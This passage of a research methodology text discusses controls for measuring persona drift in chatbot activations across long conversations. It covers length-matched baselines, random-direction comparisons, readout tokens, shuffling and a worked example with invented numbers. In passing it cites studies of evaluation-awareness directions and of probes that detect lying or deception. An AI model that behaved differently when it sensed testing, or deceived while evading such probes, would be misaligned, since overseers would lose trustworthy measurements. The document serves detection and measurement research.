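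The position direction should come from text whose content does not change systematically with position. A direction fitted to therapy transcripts would also capture the user's growing distress, so removing that direction would remove the distress signal as if it were an effect of length. One direction is probably too few, because the position signal spans several dimensions. Removing all of them would eliminate more of the position effect, but also more of any other signal in those dimensions.

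### Comparing with random directions

Researchers can also check whether the score changes more along v than along a random direction u of the same length. If Δ is the change in activation between two turns and d is the number of dimensions, the change along u averages zero and has a standard deviation of

‖Δ‖ / √d.

For ‖Δ‖ = 30 and d = 4,096, the standard deviation is 0.47, so a 6-point fall along the persona direction would be nearly 13 standard deviations. This comparison leaves the score unchanged, so it cannot destroy signal, but it is very easy to pass. A direction for politeness or token position would pass too. A harder comparison uses directions built with the same recipe as the persona direction, either from randomly relabeled responses or from an unrelated contrast such as formal and informal writing.

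Random directions are more useful as a control when a researcher has picked the best of many layers. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a direction for whether a prompt looks like a test or ordinary use, then correlated its score with a judge's rating of how clearly the model's output mentioned being tested. The highest correlation at any layer of Qwen3 32B was 0.188, but the best random direction reached 0.134, which makes the 0.188 weaker evidence of a real link. In four of the six models, random directions did better than the real one.

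An intervention also needs to be compared with a random one of the same size. Ruscio and colleagues switched off the 52 attention heads in Llama-3.2-1B that attend most to the first token, and leakage of absolute position fell by 8%. Switching off 52 random heads reduced it by 17%, so the 8% drop does not show that the selected heads were a special source of leakage.

### Pooling and the readout token

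*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* gives an idea of how much these choices can matter. It calculates how similar a model's activations are from layer to layer, using different ways of combining tokens, and reports the gap between each result and a reference value. A positive gap means the activations are more similar than the reference.

| Model | Plain average | Each token rescaled to length one, then averaged | Second token only |
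|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | −17% | +34% | +42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +24% | +41% | +41% |
| OLMo-2 7B | +41% | +41% | +35% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +41% | +44% | +16% |

Rescaling matters most in Gemma and Llama, whose first tokens have very large norms, and makes no difference in OLMo-2, whose first token has a close to normal norm. Reading one token instead of many moves Qwen's result by 25 points, in the opposite direction from Gemma's. No single correction would make the four models comparable, and a researcher who tried only one would not know how much the result depended on it.

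*Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) sorts readout tokens into fixed positions, positions tied to the signal, and aggregates over many tokens. For a persona study, these could be the last token before the reply, the words in which the chatbot describes itself, and the average over the reply. The last token before the reply is useful for studying length because its text never changes. An average over the reply mixes changes in the model with changes in topic.

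Heidari and colleagues found that the choice between reading a prompt's last token and averaging over all its tokens could change both the layers where a result appears and its sign. In Nemotron 49B, last-token readings separated tests from ordinary use only in the earliest layers, with an AUROC of about 0.8, and were near chance in later ones. Averaged readings separated the two in the middle layers as well, but with an AUROC of about 0.3, so the scores were reversed. They also report that the sign depended on which benchmark supplied the tests. In a persona study, the same problem could make a return to the assistant persona look like drift away from it.

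Activations can differ sharply between tokens only a few positions apart. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) asked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose between sooner and later rewards. The chat format puts four tokens between the user's message and the reply: an end marker, a line break, a start marker and the word "assistant". Activations for the two preferences overlapped heavily at the end marker but were cleanly separate at "assistant", three tokens later. Three extra tokens of context cannot produce a meaningful length effect, so the difference comes from which token was read. A study that read different tokens in its early and late turns could mistake this difference for drift.

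Truth probes are also sensitive to token position. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested one on models playing characters who assert falsehoods. The probe performed close to chance at the last token of the statement and much better at the end-of-turn token.

The readout does not always matter this much. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained 2,000 probes for deception and found that the choice of tokens explained 0.6% of the variance in their performance, compared with 70.6% for the pair of instructions used to train them. Most of the token options were averages over different parts of the same reply, which may be why the choice made little difference. Researchers can check whether the readout matters in a persona study by scoring the same conversations at two readouts.

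### What each comparison design leaves open

Each design below rules out one explanation for a change in score late in a conversation. The experiment has to include these comparisons, because normalizing the scores afterward cannot replace them.

| Design | Held fixed | Explanation removed | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral length-matched baseline | Number of tokens and turns | The effect of length in an ordinary chat | Whether length acts differently in the conversation under study |
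| Filler control | Number of tokens, turn structure | The effect of having more tokens | Whether the odd text has its own effect |
| Shuffled-turn control | Length, wording, subject | The order of events | Length and overall content, which both remain |
| Truncation to recent turns | The latest turns | Anything said earlier | Whether the length or the content of the earlier text mattered |
| Same late turn after different histories | The latest message | A change in what the user writes | Which feature of the history mattered |
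| Fixed test question at each turn | The question and, if supplied, the answer | Changes in topic and reply length | Length and history, which still grow together |
| Shifted position indices | Every word of the text | Added content | Whether a gap in positions is disruptive in itself |

*Rift* (2026) used a filler control to test how much length affects a measure of how many independent directions a prompt's activations occupy. In a small Qwen model, the measure averaged 0.160 for honest prompts about geography and 0.238 for prompts that told the model to lie, but the lying prompts were longer. Padding the honest prompts to the same token count raised their average to 0.179, so length explains 0.019 of the 0.078 difference, or 24%. The true figure may be higher, because the padding repeated the word "Note:" and repeated text probably adds fewer new directions than varied text would. Repetitive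 padding can also exaggerate the effect of length, as in *Measuring What Persists*.

The model must process the truncated conversation from scratch rather than reuse its stored keys and values, because those for recent turns already contain information from the deleted ones. Truncating a neutral chat in the same way also helps. If cutting both to their last four turns raises the distressing conversation's score by 3 points and the neutral chat's by 2 (invented numbers), about 1 point came from what the earlier turns said.

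An experiment that places the same late turn after different histories can vary content and length separately. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, using conversations in which users revealed a task piece by piece. They kept the users' messages, replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. In 264 conversations, this raised performance by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they repeated "Acknowledged" to match the word count of each original reply, the gain was 0.068. Removing the replies' content therefore improved performance, with no detectable further gain from shortening them.

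The confidence interval for the difference between the two versions runs from −0.039 to 0.035, so a length effect half as large as the content effect is hard to rule out. The researchers also matched the replacements to the originals by word count, and token counts differed substantially in the histories they checked. A persona study could still easily adapt the comparison by measuring the score at the same user message after the original replies, short neutral replies and long neutral replies.

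Li and colleagues measured activations in Qwen3-14B, though not along a persona direction. They replaced one reply at a time and compared activations at the end of later user messages, whose text was identical in both versions. Within the same conversation, replacements that improved the final result changed these activations slightly more than replacements that didn't affect it. When they pooled all conversations, the difference reversed, because the two groups of replacements came from different mixes of tasks. Comparisons within a conversation are therefore safer than comparisons between pooled groups.

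They also replayed some conversations without editing them, and persona studies should do the same, because rerunning the model can change the result even at the setting meant to make its output repeatable. Of 60 selected edits, only 43 had the same kind of effect in three runs. The problem is worse when researchers choose conversations for their extreme outcomes, because an unusually bad conversation will tend to go better the second time. If a team replays its ten most dramatic cases of drift with a control switched on, some of the improvement will come from selection.

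A researcher who uses a fixed test question should ask it in a separate copy of the conversation each time, as in *ContextEcho*. A single question may miss the part of the character that changed, so it helps to include both on-topic and off-topic questions.

Shifting position indices is a way to test for position effects without adding text. With rotary encoding, the shift has to open a gap between earlier and later tokens, because moving every token by the same amount has no effect on attention logits. The masked padding used by Liu opens such a gap, and accuracy fell as the gap grew, from 93% with about 8,000 masked tokens to 73% with 24,000 and 52% with 32,000. A fall in persona score after a shift would show that the score responds to an unnatural input, but it would be weak evidence about ordinary long conversations.

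### Why a real change can survive shuffling

If a score falls as far in a shuffled conversation as in the original, the drop can still reflect a real change in character. Fifteen messages from a despairing user, for example, may lower the score through their tone in any order. The equal drop rules out only explanations that depend on message order, such as gradual persuasion. Separating the effect of tone from that of length requires a neutral baseline.

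*A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) compared the same passages of human writing after intact, sentence-shuffled, reversed and word-scrambled versions of the preceding text. Sentence order mattered mainly over short distances, while the long-range influence came from content. If a chatbot's context works similarly, turn 2 may affect turn 40 through its subject and tone, and hardly at all through its place in the sequence.

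Token order affects activations. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) measured how strongly the activations of a passage and of the answer after it vary together, and how much this coupling rises toward the final layer. The rise was larger for text in its original order than for shuffled text with the same tokens, by 0.228 when the researchers shuffled individual tokens and by 0.120 when they shuffled blocks of four. The original and shuffled texts were the same length, so length cannot explain either difference. The size of the shuffled unit matters, and results from shuffling words do not carry over to shuffling turns.

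Shuffling turns can also make a conversation incoherent. *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* shuffled the turns of training dialogues, which mainly damaged the links between later turns and earlier ones. In a shuffled conversation, the user may refer to "that second option" before anyone has mentioned options, and this incoherence could change the persona score. Moving each question together with its answer limits the problem, and keeping the final exchange in place ensures that the measured reply follows the same message in both versions.

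### A worked transcript

In an example with invented numbers, a user becomes increasingly distressed over a 40-turn chat with a chatbot, and the persona score falls from 20.0 to 14.0. In a neutral chat with the same number of tokens and turns, it falls from 20.0 to 17.5. The norm falls from 100 to 95 in both chats.

| | Start | End | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressing transcript, raw score | 20.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 |
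| Neutral chat, raw score | 20.0 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| Distressing transcript, cosine score | 0.200 | 0.147 | 0.053 |
| Neutral chat, cosine score | 0.200 | 0.184 | 0.016 |

The raw score falls by 6.0 points, but it also falls by 2.5 points in the neutral chat, so 42% of the drop is generic and 3.5 points exceed the baseline. The cosine score falls by 0.053, compared with 0.016 in the neutral chat, so about 30% of its drop is generic.

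The two figures differ because they treat the norm differently. A 5% fall in norm at an unchanged angle lowers a score of 20 to 19, which accounts for 1 point of the drop in each conversation. The other 5.0 points in the transcript and 1.5 points in the neutral chat come from the activation turning away from the persona direction. The raw score counts the point lost to the norm as generic drift, so the generic share is 2.5 of 6.0 points, or 42%. The cosine score excludes that point from both conversations, so the share is 1.5 of 5.0 points, or 30%. The transcript's drop exceeds the neutral chat's by 3.5 points under either score, so this excess is a better figure to report than the percentage.

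This agreement depends on the two norms falling together. If the neutral chat's norm had stayed at 100, its cosine would have fallen by 0.025, and the generic share calculated from cosines would be about 48%, higher than the share calculated from raw scores.

Both calculations assume that effects add, so that length lowers the score by the same number of points in the distressing conversation as in the neutral one. Length might instead lower the score by the same proportion in each. The neutral chat kept 87.5% of its score. If length had the same proportional effect on the distressing conversation, content alone would have lowered its score from 20.0 to 16.0, and length would then have lowered it to 14.0. Length would account for 2.0 points of the 6.0-point drop, or 33%. The four raw scores fit both assumptions equally well.

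A short conversation with the same distressing content would separate the effect of the content from its interaction with length. If it scored 18.0, then 2.0 points of the 3.5-point excess would come from the content and 1.5 from the interaction.

One neutral chat is also a poor estimate of the baseline. If 20 neutral chats had an average fall of 2.5 points and a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% confidence interval for the average would run from about 1.8 to 3.2. The generic share of the transcript's 6.0-point fall could then be anywhere from 30% to 53%, before allowing for noise in the transcript itself.

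### Reading the results

With a neutral baseline, a cosine score and some measure of behavior, a researcher can distinguish most of the explanations that matter.

| Pattern | Reading it supports |
|---|---|
| Raw scores fall equally in both conversations, cosine scores stay flat and behavior does not change | Length effect, through the norm |
| Raw and cosine scores fall equally in both, and behavior does not change | Length effect on the angle, with no visible change of character |
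| Scores fall equally in both, and behavior changes in both | Length effect that includes a real change of character |
| The score falls only in the conversation under study, and behavior changes with it | Content effect |
| The score falls in both but further in the conversation under study, and behavior changes more there | Both length and content |
| The shuffled conversation falls as far as the original, while the neutral one stays flat | Content effect that does not depend on order |
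| The score falls only in the conversation under study, behavior stays the same, and a persona direction built from other prompts does not fall | Changed meaning of the direction |
| The sign of the change depends on the readout token | No conclusion until the researcher explains the disagreement |

These readings are reliable only if the behavioral test covers the behavior that made the drift worrying. A judge who rates politeness will miss a chatbot that has politely begun to endorse a delusion, and the drift would then look like a length effect or a change in the direction's meaning.

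A study that reports persona drift should give at least the following:

- the number of tokens in context at each measured turn, along with the turn number and the length of the reply;
- the raw score, the norm and the cosine score, all from the same activations;
- the layer, the readout tokens and the way of averaging them, with results for at least one other readout;
- scores from several neutral length-matched conversations, shown separately and not only as a difference;
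- results before and after any correction, as Ozmen and Majumdar recommend for differences in length;
- the number of conversations that reached each turn, and standard errors calculated by conversation;
- a measure of behavior at the same turns.

Most of these controls require no new experiments. The researcher can compute the norm and cosine from existing activations and get the token counts from the transcripts. The main extra work is running the neutral conversations and the behavioral test.
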